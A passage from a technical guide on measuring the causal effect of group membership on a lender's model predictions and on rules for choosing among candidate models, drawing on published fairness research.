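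The lender should use the same folds and propensity scores for all candidates, so that errors from either affect the candidates' validation scores in similar ways. It should not reuse the nuisance models from a candidate's training penalty. Training will have reduced the effect as those models estimated it, including their errors, so reusing them in validation would make the candidate look fairer than it is.

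### When the gap between groups is enough

If the attribute has no confounders, the lender needs no nuisance models, because the ACE on predictions equals the gap in mean predictions. For group 1,

E[Ŷ | G = 1] = E[Ŷ(1) | G = 1] = E[Ŷ(1)]

The first equality holds because people in group 1 already have the prediction that goes with group 1. The second holds because, without confounding, their potential predictions have the same average as everyone else's. The same argument applies to group 0, and subtracting gives

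E[Ŷ | G = 1] − E[Ŷ | G = 0] = E[Ŷ(1)] − E[Ŷ(0)] = ACE

Mediators do not affect this result. If group membership lowers income and the candidate uses income, both the gap and the ACE include that effect.

When there is confounding, *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) splits the gap into the total effect and a difference in spurious effects, the part that comes from confounders. In the age example, 0.12 of the 0.19 gap is causal and 0.07 is spurious. Even when the spurious part is small, some of the gap may be indirect. In the Adult census data, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) finds a gap of about 19 percentage points between women and men in the chance of having a low income, and attributes about 16 points to the direct effect under its assumed graph.

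The assumption of no confounding is most plausible for attributes fixed before the other variables in the data. Nabi and Shpitser, for example, treat sex as randomly assigned at conception. Even then, if a dataset includes only people who applied for a loan, its men and women can differ in ways that sex did not cause. Where the assumption holds, findings about the gap in mean predictions apply to the ACE. Findings about the gap in selection rates apply to the ACE on the final yes-or-no decision, but not to the ACE on the score behind it.

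### The standard error

For an unconfounded attribute, the standard error of the ACE is that of a difference between two means. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group and each group has 1,000 people,

SE = √(0.25²/1,000 + 0.25²/1,000) = 0.011

A 95 percent interval extends about 0.022 on either side of the estimate. Candidate A's effect of 0.120 is clearly not zero, since its interval runs from 0.098 to 0.142. Candidate E's interval runs from −0.002 to 0.042, so the lender cannot tell whether E has any effect. The standard error depends most on the size of the smaller group. If only 100 of the 2,000 applicants belonged to group 1, it would be 0.026.

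With confounders, the doubly robust formula gives a simple, general way to compute the standard error. The expression in its square brackets is one person's contribution to the estimate, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these contributions divided by √n. Unequal weights increase the standard error. In the age example, the weights reduce the 1,000 people in group 1 to the equivalent of 800 and those in group 0 to about 857, which raises the standard error only from 0.011 to 0.012. For the plug-in estimator, the spread of the individual terms does not include the error in the regressions, so the lender should resample the data many times and refit the regressions each time. If some borrowers have several loans, it should resample borrowers rather than loans.

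As with the losses, a comparison between two candidates is usually more precise than either estimate alone. Suppose the difference between C's and D's predictions for the same person has a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. The standard error of the difference between their effects is √(0.05²/1,000 + 0.05²/1,000) ≈ 0.0022. The gap of 0.020 between C and D is about nine standard errors, even though their separate intervals overlap.

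### Why small absolute effects look too large

The table of candidates shows absolute values, and these are biased upward near zero. If a candidate's true ACE is zero, its estimate will be positive in some samples and negative in others, and the errors average out. The absolute value turns every error into a positive number. With normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.011, the average absolute estimate is

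0.011 × √(2/π) = 0.009

A candidate with no effect would therefore typically get a larger estimate than F's 0.005. The bias shrinks quickly as the true effect grows. The average absolute estimate is about 0.010 when the true effect is 0.005, but 0.0203 when the true effect is 0.020.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove the same for common measures of how much a model's accuracy or error rates differ between groups. The general reason is Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. Ordinary bootstrapping does not remove the bias, because resampling adds more noise, and the resulting intervals can miss the true disparity far too often. On the Adult data, standard measures indicated statistically significant disparities between groups that were no longer significant after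 Lum and colleagues corrected for the noise.

The simplest remedy is for the lender to report each ACE as a positive or negative number with its interval, and take the absolute value only when a selection rule needs it. The lender can also correct the squared effect by subtracting the squared standard error from the squared estimate, which is equivalent to applying the variance formula of Lum and colleagues to two groups. For E this gives 0.020² − 0.011² = 0.00028, or an effect of about 0.017. For F the result is negative, so sampling noise alone could easily account for the estimate.

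### Effects on predictions and effects on outcomes

Selecting a model for its accuracy can undermine a fairness estimate that depends on the same model. Nabi and Shpitser demonstrate this in a simulation with 4,000 data points, split into training and validation sets. The attribute was set by a simulated coin toss. Two correlated baseline variables and a binary mediator also influenced the outcome, with several interactions among the variables. Under the equations that generated the data, the attribute's direct effect on the outcome is a difference of about 3.06, though the paper's text describes it as a ratio.

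Nabi and Shpitser first estimated the effect with methods that do not depend on a correct outcome model. A weighted estimator, which used only the models of the attribute and the mediator, gave 3.01. A triply robust estimator, which also uses an outcome model but requires only two of the three models to be right, gave the same answer even with a wrong outcome model. They then searched over linear regressions with different sets of interactions, constrained the direct effect to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and kept the regression with the smallest prediction error. Before they applied the constraint, the triply robust estimate was almost the same for every regression they tried.

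They then repeated the exercise with a plug-in estimator and a wrong outcome model that left out most of the interactions. The estimated effect was 2.7 instead of about 3. They constrained this estimate to the same range, and the plug-in estimate for the constrained model fell within it. But the triply robust estimator gave a direct effect of 3.07 when they used the constrained model's coefficients in it. They conclude that selecting a model by its predictive performance is safe only if the fairness estimate does not rely on the model being selected and the models it does rely on are correct.

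This result does not apply to a lender scoring the effect on predictions. The robust estimator uses the observed outcomes, and 3.07 is almost exactly the attribute's effect on those outcomes, which no constraint on a model can change. The result shows that the constrained model described the world inaccurately, not that its predictions would change by 3.07 if the attribute changed. For an effect on predictions, the candidate replaces the outcome model, and the lender knows exactly what the candidate outputs for any input. The lender can therefore measure a candidate's effect correctly even if the candidate describes repayment poorly.

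The direct effect shows how much this simplifies the task. The lender switches the group input for applicants in group 0 only and computes

Direct effect = (1/n) Σ [ (1 − Gᵢ) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) ] × [ f(1, Mᵢ, Xᵢ) − f(0, Mᵢ, Xᵢ) ]

where f is the candidate and M the mediators. The weights make group 0 resemble the whole population in its confounders, while the mediators keep the values they have in group 0. The only nuisance model is the propensity score. As Di Stefano and colleagues point out, the natural direct effect depends on which group serves as the baseline, so using group 1 instead can give a different number.

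Nabi and Benkeser tested the distinction between predictions and outcomes. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 people, and deliberately left an interaction out of the outcome regression. They then adjusted the predictions to remove an unfair effect, using four estimators of that effect. None of the adjusted models reached the lowest possible squared error. But the plug-in estimator and a weighted estimator like the formula above still brought the effect on predictions close to zero in the larger samples. Both average the model's own predictions, whereas the estimator that weights the observed outcomes did not bring the effect close to zero. The robust estimator, which also uses observed outcomes, gave less clear results but seemed to leave an effect above zero.

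The plug-in estimator thus fails in Nabi and Shpitser's simulation but works in this one because the two simulations estimate different effects. In a further test with 100 covariates, the two prediction-based estimators did better than the robust estimator on both loss and fairness, although Nabi and Benkeser had expected the robust estimator to do best in small samples. A team should therefore score candidates by putting predictions, not outcomes, into whichever formula it uses. It should also choose the propensity and mediator models before it compares the candidates.

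Nabi and Shpitser's warning applies in full when the team needs the effect on real outcomes. The business-necessity argument, for example, makes that effect the target for legitimate paths. The team then has to estimate how much group membership affects repayment, and it should not use a candidate model's own predictions as the model of repayment.

The warning also applies to a vendor's model that the team cannot rerun. Recorded predictions are enough for the three total-effect estimators, but the direct-effect formula requires predictions for altered inputs. Nabi and Shpitser faced this problem with the proprietary COMPAS tool and fitted an approximation to its scores. They estimated a direct effect of race with an odds ratio of 2.1, which depends on the quality of the approximation.

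### The estimator's influence on training

The choice of estimator matters even more during training, because it can change the candidate model itself. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) generated 5,000 data points with one mediator, withheld 20 percent of the outcomes and constrained the direct effect to between −0.05 and 0.05. They used four estimators, all valid in this setting, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Because of random noise in the outcome, no model can achieve a squared error below 1.

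| Estimator used in the constraint | Direct effect after training | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (unconstrained) | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Plug-in | 0.05 | 3.46 |
| Weighted | 0.05 | 5.01 |
| Mixed (propensity score and outcome model) | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| Robust (all three models) | 0.05 | 4.87 |

The differences arise because, as in Nabi and Shpitser's Adult experiment, the predictions average over any variable whose model the constraint has altered. The weighted and robust estimators involve the models of both the attribute and the mediator, so their predictions can use only the baseline variable. The mixed estimator lets predictions use the mediator and has the lowest error of the four. The most robust estimator is therefore not necessarily the best one to use in training. These differences do not affect validation, where the estimator measures a finished model without changing it.

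In a second simulation on the same data, Nabi and colleagues tried to avoid the averaging. They rewrote the outcome regression so that the direct effect is a single coefficient, and set that coefficient to zero. This reduced the squared error only from 3.50 to 3.38. Two hybrid methods, which also reweight the people in the data, reduced it to 1.17 and 1.57. In a third simulation, with two mediators and an unfair path-specific effect of 2.39, the squared error was 2.48 with the original method, 1.91 with the rewritten regression and 1.13 with a hybrid method.

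The hybrid models have near-zero effects in the reweighted population, with almost no apparent loss of accuracy. In the original population of the second simulation, however, Nabi and Benkeser's formula for squared error implies that removing the direct effect of 2.19 would raise the error to at least about 1.9. Both hybrid models have a lower error, so a direct effect on their predictions must still remain in that population. A lender that trains candidate models in this way should use the validation set without the training weights to compute their effects.

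## What a small average effect can hide

An average causal effect (ACE) of zero means that changing the attribute leaves the average prediction unchanged. The attribute can still have large effects on individual predictions, along single causal paths, and on final decisions. Selecting for a low ACE therefore can't distinguish such a model from one that ignores the attribute.

### Effects that cancel between people

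Suppose half of the lender's 2,000 applicants live in cities and half in rural areas. A new candidate predicts 0.80 for city applicants in group 1 and 0.70 for those in group 0. For rural applicants it does the opposite, with 0.70 in group 1 and 0.80 in group 0. If there is no confounding, the effect is +0.10 in the cities and −0.10 in the countryside, so

ACE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = 0

This beats even candidate F's ACE of 0.005, although every applicant's prediction depends on group membership. With an approval cut-off of 0.75, the lender would approve only city applicants in group 1 and rural applicants in group 0.

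Such effects are easy to detect once someone looks for them. If predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each area has 500 people from each group, the standard error of each area's effect is 0.016, so an effect of 0.10 is about six standard errors from zero.

Training for a low ACE can itself cause positive and negative effects to cancel. In Nabi and Benkeser's squared-error example, the attribute raised everyone's outcome by 0.75. Their formula implies that the adjusted model has an effect of about +0.2 where the two groups are equally common and about −0.5 where either group is rarest. The average effect is zero, but few people have an effect close to zero.

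### Effects that cancel between paths

The ACE is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, so they can cancel. In a linear example from Plečko and Bareinboim's *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, the attribute changes the outcome directly by α. It also changes a mediator by β, and each unit of the mediator changes the outcome by γ. In a model that has learned these coefficients, the attribute's total effect is α + βγ.

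Suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers income by $6,000 and the model adds 0.01 to the predicted repayment probability for every $1,000 of income. The indirect effect is then −0.06. If the model also adds 0.06 for belonging to group 1, the ACE is zero, but two applicants with the same income from different groups get predictions 0.06 apart.

If these coefficients also describe repayment accurately, the unconstrained model has both the lowest loss and an ACE of zero, so no other candidate can beat it on either score. Removing the direct effect would treat applicants with equal incomes alike, but it would raise the loss and move the ACE to −0.06.

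Whether the direct effect is unfair depends on the team's view of fairness. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) mention a college that might allow the direct use of race for affirmative action while guarding against its indirect influence through biased tests. A lender with a similar policy might accept the +0.06 as compensation, but a lender barred from using group membership at all could not.

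### Equal averages and unequal decisions

A cut-off can create a disparity in decisions even when the average predictions are equal. Suppose that if everyone belonged to group 0, a quarter of applicants would have a prediction of 0.50, half 0.70 and a quarter 0.90. If everyone belonged to group 1, all would have 0.70, perhaps because the lender has less informative data on that group. Both averages are 0.70, so the ACE is zero.

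| Approval cut-off | Approved if all in group 1 | Approved if all in group 0 | ACE on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 percent | 75 percent | +0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 percent | 25 percent | −0.25 |

The direction of the disparity depends on the cut-off, which the lender may change after choosing the model.

One remedy is to compare whole distributions. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes the attribute and tests whether the distribution of predictions stays within a chosen tolerance of the original. The distance between distributions runs from 0 to 1, and the tolerance lets a team ignore trivial differences, such as average ratings of 73 percent for photos of men and 73.5 percent for photos of women. But the test changes only the attribute, so it misses effects through mediators. It would also miss the effects in the city and rural example, where half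 the predictions are 0.80 and half are 0.70 whichever group everyone belongs to.

### Effects that the data cannot determine

All these checks assume that the lender can compute the effects. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed data determine its value. A hidden common cause can make an effect unidentifiable, because different values of the effect would then fit the same data equally well, however much data the lender collected.

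Hidden confounding is a smaller problem for a finished model's predictions than for real outcomes. A hidden factor that influences both income and repayment does not bias the direct effect on the prediction, because the model uses only recorded inputs. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) use this simplification in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, so only the mediators' response to the attribute remains uncertain. Hidden causes that link the attribute to the inputs still matter, and those that link one mediator to another matter if the team wants to separate the paths through them.

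Nabi and Shpitser give three options when an unfair path-specific effect is not identifiable:

- Measure the hidden variable, or find a reliable proxy for it.
- Constrain an identifiable effect that includes the unfair path along with others. This limits discrimination only if the larger effect is at least as big as the unfair one, for example because all the paths work in the same direction. If the unfair effect is −0.06 and the other paths contribute +0.05, the combined effect is −0.01 and would pass a limit of 0.02.
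- Calculate bounds on the effect. Such bounds existed for the direct effect with a discrete mediator, but finding them in general was an open problem.

Nabi and Shpitser reject another solution, proposed by Zhang, Wu and Wu in 2017, which is to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable. If the original graph represents what the team believes about how discrimination works, a model that is fair under the altered graph may still discriminate in reality. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". In fields such as recidivism prediction, they would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a correction that preserves discrimination.

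### How much hidden confounding changes the verdict

Some of the lender's conclusions could change if the data omit a factor that differs between the groups. Suppose 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0 grew up in a certain region. The data do not record region, and group membership did not cause it. Within each group, candidate E's predictions are 0.10 higher for people from that region. The hidden factor then adds (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.10 = 0.02 to the estimated ACE, so if E's estimate is +0.020, its true effect is zero. If the percentages were swapped, the same estimate would imply a true effect of +0.040.

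A factor would have to be much stronger to account for all of candidate A's effect of 0.120, such as one with a 40-point difference between the groups and a 0.30 difference in predictions. The bias also differs between candidates because they rely on the inputs to different degrees, so it can change their ranking.

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) studied a stricter measure, the average squared change in a person's prediction when race changes. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from canceling. They built a predictor that was fair if there was no hidden confounding, then calculated how unfair it would be if the unexplained parts of the inputs were correlated.

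Kilbertus and colleagues first predicted law students' grades from their prior grades and admission test scores. Unfairness rose noticeably with even a small correlation, changed only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. They suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. The fair predictor remained fairer than two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without. The ranking was the same on a survey of British health service staff. However, the scores are not fully comparable, because they scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much changing race would alter those predictions.

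Schröder and colleagues found that ignoring hidden confounding could leave a supposedly fair model with a clear effect. They calculated upper and lower bounds on each effect for an assumed strength of confounding, and trained one model to keep the worst-case effect small. The table gives the bounds averaged over five runs on synthetic data with confounding on the direct path.

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
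|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The model in the middle row satisfied its own fairness check, but its direct effect was still at least 0.05 on average. Its bounds had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across runs, so the models from some runs were probably almost fair and others considerably worse. In another application, to sentences for drug offenders, the unconstrained model predicted much longer terms for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar terms for both. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so this shows only that the method changes the predictions in the intended direction.

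Other data problems can be just as damaging. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined wrong outcome labels, people missing from the data, and company policies that influence outcomes. All 14 benchmark datasets they studied had at least one of these problems. They trained a model on the Adult census data to have equal error rates across groups, then allowed for up to 5 percent wrong labels and 5 percent missing people. In the worst case, the difference in error rates could be as large as the measure allows.

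Gaps in selection rates were more robust because they do not depend on recorded outcomes. The ACE on predictions does not depend on them either, but the loss does. A lender usually knows whether people repaid only if it approved them, but it can run a candidate model on everyone who applied. It should therefore estimate the ACE on all applicants, because an estimate from approved applicants alone may not hold for the people the model will be used on.

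### Partly known graphs

Data can reveal that two variables are independent given others, but several causal graphs may imply the same pattern of independence. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses graphs in which some links have no direction. It adds the prediction to the graph as an effect of every input and shows that the attribute's total effect on the prediction is identifiable exactly when every link that touches the attribute has a direction.

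This result helps with attributes fixed at birth. Income cannot change a person's sex, so every link between sex and a later variable must point away from sex. The lender can then compute the total effect without knowing how income, education and savings affect one another, provided there is no hidden confounding or selection bias. The method does not cover path-specific effects.

If some links at the attribute have no direction, Zuo and colleagues compute the unfairness under every valid combination of directions and penalize the average. A lender comparing finished models should report the range as well, because an average effect of 0.05 could come from two possible graphs with effects of 0.01 and 0.09.

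In simulations, a model that used only inputs the attribute could not affect had almost no unfairness but a much higher error. At some penalty strengths, the penalized model was nearly as fair, and its error was close to the unconstrained model's. In a dataset of 32,581 borrowers, every other variable was an effect of age, so the restricted model was not possible, but the penalty could still reduce the difference between average predictions at ages 23 and 30.

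### Discrimination through associated features

A fairness intervention can also move discrimination from the attribute to a feature associated with it. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination. They illustrate it with interest rates that past loan officers set according to salary and race:

Rate = base rate − salary − race

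Salary and race are numerical scores with an average of zero, and higher race scores stand for white applicants. Zip code had no influence on the rate, but its score has a correlation r with race. A model trained on these data without race learns

Rate = base rate − salary − r × zip code

If r is 0.5 and both scores have the same spread, the rate now changes by half a point for each point of the zip-code score. A one-point difference in the race score still corresponds to an average difference of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the rate, all of it through the zip code. The model's rates now amount to redlining, the practice of denying services or charging more because of where people live.

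The ACE reflects a model's use of zip code as a proxy for race only if the causal graph has an arrow from race to zip code. If the team treats zip code as a confounder instead, the graph has no causal path from race to the prediction, and the model's ACE is exactly zero.

Grabowicz and colleagues found that leading fair-learning methods could induce discrimination in this way, or reverse its direction, on synthetic and real data. To prevent this, they train the model with race as an input and then average its predictions over the distribution of race, so that the other features keep the influence they had. In the interest-rate example, this gives the base rate minus salary, with no weight on zip code. They report that such models had relatively high accuracy and smaller disparities between groups. The lender can check for induced discrimination by comparing how strongly each candidate and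 the unconstrained model respond to zip code.

### Fair policies that everyone might reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even a perfectly measured causal effect may be the wrong thing to constrain. In their example, a college can admit a fixed share of applicants and wants both more graduates and a more diverse class. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation and test scores. The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants and found the best policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy gave the college both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group.

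They prove that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants, under mild conditions. So everyone who values both goals, or who values graduation and is neutral about diversity, would prefer some other policy.

One of their definitions even requires a lottery. Under it, applicants with the same race and test score must have the same average chance of admission as they would if their race were different. The applicants with the highest chance must therefore keep that chance, on average, after a change of race. No chance can be higher, so every chance they might have in the other group must equal it. If any test score is possible after a change of race, everyone in the other group must have the highest chance. The same argument, applied to the other group, gives all remaining applicants that chance too, so the college has to ignore test scores altogether.

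Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. If changing race shifted every applicant's score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the definition with cut-offs that differ by that amount. They consider such uniform effects unlikely.

The proof does not cover a limit on the ACE alone. For effects of race on decisions, it requires fairness within at least two categories of applicants, whereas the ACE averages over everyone. With two groups, a lender can choose a cut-off for each. The number of loans it can make and the requirement of zero ACE may together determine both cut-offs, and the resulting policy would still have the efficient form. That policy might still be dominated, but the theorem does not prove it.

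The argument also depends on people judging policies only by their results. Nabi and Shpitser instead cite a court's test for employment discrimination: whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race. Someone who accepts this test could reject a policy even if it produced more graduates and more diversity. The efficient policies also generally use a different cut-off for each group, and Grabowicz and colleagues note that the law often forbids using protected attributes in decisions. The college or lender may therefore not be allowed to adopt the better alternative.

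Plečko and Bareinboim cite the result as evidence of a conflict between fairness and utility. They then measure how much removing each path increases the loss, which lets a team keep a path it considers legitimate. Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the causal constraints and choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity among its goals. They concede that this requires estimates of what each decision would cause and agreement on how much to value diversity.

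### What to report beside the ACE

For each candidate, the lender can report the ACE together with the effects for subgroups, for each path and for decisions. The numbers below for candidates C and E are invented, and we assume that 60 percent of applicants are aged 40 or over.

| Measure | Candidate C | Candidate E |
|---|---|---|
| ACE on predictions | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Effect at age 40 or over | 0.050 | 0.090 |
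| Effect under age 40 | 0.050 | −0.085 |
| Direct effect | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Indirect effect | 0.040 | −0.050 |
| Effect on the approval rate | 0.060 | 0.120 |

E looks fairer than C on ACE alone, but C has a smaller effect in all the other rows. The signs matter because absolute values would hide that E's positive and negative effects cancel out.

The lender should choose a few subgroups before it sees the scores. With 100 people from each group in a subgroup, the standard error is about 0.035, so an effect of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. Searching through dozens of subgroups would also produce false alarms. The lender should calculate approval rates at the planned cut-off and at others it might adopt, along with the number of loans it expects people in each group to repay. If the ACE is close to a limit, the lender should state how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to push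 the ACE past that limit, so that people who know the applicants can judge whether one that strong is plausible.

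## Rules for picking one model

A selection rule uses the candidates' two scores to pick one model. *Fair Enough?* lists five criteria from earlier work on biased language models: the lowest loss, the highest accuracy, inspection of the trade-off curve by eye, the best value of one score within a limit on the other, and the smallest distance to an ideal point. The first two don't account for fairness, and a lender that used loss alone would deploy candidate A. Rules that use both scores differ in which model they pick, and on the lender's table the choice can be B, C, E or F.

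In the formulas below, L is a candidate's validation loss and U is the absolute value of its ACE.

### A limit on one score

The simplest rule sets a limit on the ACE and takes the most predictive candidate within it:

Minimize L subject to U ≤ 0.05

C, E and F meet this limit, and C has the lowest loss of the three, so the lender deploys C.

The lender can set such a limit before it trains any models, and the limit means the same thing whichever candidates result. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness*, prefer limits to penalties for this reason. They found that practitioners could set a limit for each goal independently, whereas the weights on several penalties could interact in unexpected ways. A regulator may also have already set the limit.

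The drawback is that a tiny change in estimated ACE can change which model is selected. C's estimated ACE is exactly at the limit of 0.050. If it had been 0.051, the rule would have selected E, and the loss would have been 0.013 nats higher. That 0.001 change is much smaller than the estimate's standard error of 0.011. The rule also doesn't take into account that E's ACE is 0.030 lower than C's.

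The lender can instead limit the loss and take the fairest candidate that remains:

Minimize U subject to L ≤ lowest loss + 0.010

The lowest loss is 0.480, so only A and B qualify, and B has the lower ACE. This version of the rule suits a lender that knows how much predictive performance it can give up. A tolerance of 0.010 nats lowers the typical probability a model assigns to the actual outcome by about 1 percent, from 0.619 to 0.613.

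Some limit on the loss is essential, because a model that predicts the same thing for everyone has an ACE of zero. *Fair Enough?* reports a likely example. The task was to predict people's professions from their online biographies, and fairness meant recognizing each profession equally well in every demographic group. When the researchers selected one method's model by fairness alone, they got a perfect fairness score on the test data and an accuracy of 29.8 percent. Professors made up 29.9 percent of the training data, so the model had probably learned to call almost everyone a professor.

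### Fairness at no cost

Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, set the tolerance for lost performance to zero. They first trained 96 ordinary neural networks and kept the one that performed best on the validation data (which they call development data). They then trained networks with a fairness intervention and picked the fairest one that performed at least as well. Some model always qualifies, because setting the fairness penalty to zero gives the ordinary model.

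On the lender's table that answer is A, since every other candidate has a higher loss. Islam and colleagues did better because they varied everything else along with the penalty, combining the 96 settings for features such as layer size, learning rate and dropout with 10 values of λ. This gave 960 models for each of two fairness methods. On the COMPAS data, many of these were at least as accurate as the best ordinary model and fairer on every measure they used. Keeping the ordinary model's settings and varying only λ requires just 10 models but worked less well.

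They suggest that model multiplicity makes this possible, and that a fairness penalty can reduce overfitting, as other penalties do. Part of the advantage may also be luck, because the search for a fair model had ten times as many chances as the search for an ordinary one.

Their performance measures included accuracy, which changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off, so many models tie or nearly tie. Cross-entropy loss changes whenever a predicted probability changes. A lender that allows no increase in loss will therefore reject models whose extra loss is too small to matter, so a small tolerance is more sensible.

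### Using the limit to decide what to train next

A limit can also guide the search for candidates. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, tune ordinary settings such as the depth of a decision tree. From the models trained so far, they estimate how well each untried setting would predict and how unfair it would be, with a margin of uncertainty for both. They then train the setting with the highest value of

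Expected improvement × probability of meeting the fairness limit

where the improvement is over the best model so far that meets the limit. Suppose one setting has an expected improvement of 0.010 and a 20 percent chance of meeting the limit, while another has an expected improvement of 0.004 and a 90 percent chance. The products are 0.0020 and 0.0036, so the more modest setting comes first. Until some model meets the limit, the search looks only at the probability. At the end it returns the most accurate model within the limit, which is the lender's first rule with accuracy in place of loss.

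Perrone and colleagues limited the gap in selection rates to 0.05 and tuned random forests, which average many decision trees, on the Adult data. Their method found its best fair model five times faster than random search. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which doesn't take the limit into account, could get stuck among accurate but unfair models, and in one run it found no acceptable model. Two methods that search for the whole Pareto frontier found a better frontier overall but worse models within the limit. A lender should therefore search only for models within its limit if it already knows that limit, and search for the frontier if it is still deciding.

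The method was also competitive with specialized fairness techniques. With a linear model and a limit of 0.10 on the Adult data, its error was 17.5 percent, compared with 16.4, 18.7 and 23.7 percent for three techniques designed for linear models. All four errors were measured on the validation data used for tuning, so they are probably a little too low.

### The lowest worst rank

A lender may have no particular limit in mind. Cotter and colleagues faced this problem when they tuned the learning rates of constrained models, and their solution was to rank the candidates on each score and look at the worse of the two ranks:

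Minimize max(rank of L, rank of U)

Rank 1 is the best, and if two candidates tie, the one with the lower loss wins. The table shows the ranks and the distances that the next rule uses.

| Candidate | Loss rank | ACE rank | Worst rank | Rescaled loss | Rescaled ACE | Distance to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
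| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| F | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

C wins because the worse of its two ranks is better than any other candidate's. No other candidate can beat the winner on both scores, because that candidate would also rank better on both and would have won instead.

The original rule ranks candidates by how far they violate their worst constraint, not by the ACE. With a single limit, both rankings are the same, since subtracting 0.05 from every ACE leaves the order unchanged. The limit therefore doesn't affect the choice, and the rule could pick a candidate that breaks the limit even though others meet it. A lender with a binding limit should first remove the candidates that break it.

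Cotter and colleagues tried several such rules and found none that was perfect. Their rank rule improved the result of one training run on bank marketing data, where the model had to respect limits on how often it made positive predictions in five age groups. The last model of the run always predicted the more common outcome and had a test error of 11.4 percent. The rank rule compared all the models from the run by their scores on the training data and picked one with a test error of 9.6 percent that still met the limits.

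Ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between models. Moving from A to B raises validation loss by 0.004 nats and moving from E to F raises it by 0.045, but each counts as one rank. The ranks also depend on which other candidates are in the set.

### The smallest distance to an ideal point

The distance rule keeps the sizes. It imagines a perfect candidate with the lowest loss and the lowest ACE in the set, and picks the real candidate closest to it. Because the two scores have different ranges, the lender first rescales each so that the best candidate scores 0 and the worst scores 1:

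l = (L − lowest L) / (highest L − lowest L)

u = (U − lowest U) / (highest U − lowest U)

Minimize √(l² + u²)

For E, l is 0.035/0.080 = 0.44 and u is 0.015/0.115 = 0.13, so the distance is 0.46. This makes E the choice, though C is almost as close at 0.48. The closest candidate is always on the Pareto frontier, because improving one score without changing the other shortens the distance.

*Fair Enough?* recommends putting the scores on a common scale, but its results use the plain distance to a point where accuracy and fairness are both 100 percent. This works acceptably when both scores are percentages. The lender's equivalent would be the unscaled distance to a loss of zero and an ACE of zero, which picks B. Most of each candidate's distance then comes from loss that no model could avoid, so differences in ACE hardly affect the choice. *Fair Enough?* likewise notes that moving the ideal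 point towards unattainable performance favors the models that predict best.

The choice of selection rule can also change which debiasing method looks best. In the paper's comparison of four methods on the biography data, which used seven rules to pick a model from each, every method came out best under at least one rule.

Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, used a more elaborate distance rule to set motor-insurance premiums. They combined two fairer pricing models in many different ways, found the Pareto frontier for accuracy and three kinds of fairness, and chose the point with the highest value of

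Distance to worst point / (distance to best point + distance to worst point)

Before measuring distances, they weighted accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness at 0.3 each, and counterfactual fairness at 0.1. Of the three fairness measures, counterfactual fairness is the closest to the average causal effect (ACE).

On a dataset of 100,000 policies, the most accurate model had a typical error of 459.1 and a median estimated effect of gender on the premium of about −20. The chosen combination had an error of 462.7 and an effect of about −1. One of the two models in the combination had nearly the same error, 462.9, and an effect of 0.1. A team concerned mainly with causal effects would have preferred that model, but counterfactual fairness had a small weight, so the smaller effect had little influence on the choice.

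With equal weights, this rule would pick F for the lender. It divides each score by the square root of the sum of all the models' squared scores on that measure. The losses then range only from 0.42 to 0.49, while the ACEs range from 0.03 to 0.78, so the choice depends almost entirely on the ACE. This is risky when the frontier contains a useless model, as it did in the insurance study. Boonen and colleagues found combinations with near-perfect fairness and very poor accuracy, and they suspect that these assigned every customer the same premium.

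### A weighted sum

A lender that can put a price on unfairness can add the two scores together:

Minimize L + w × U

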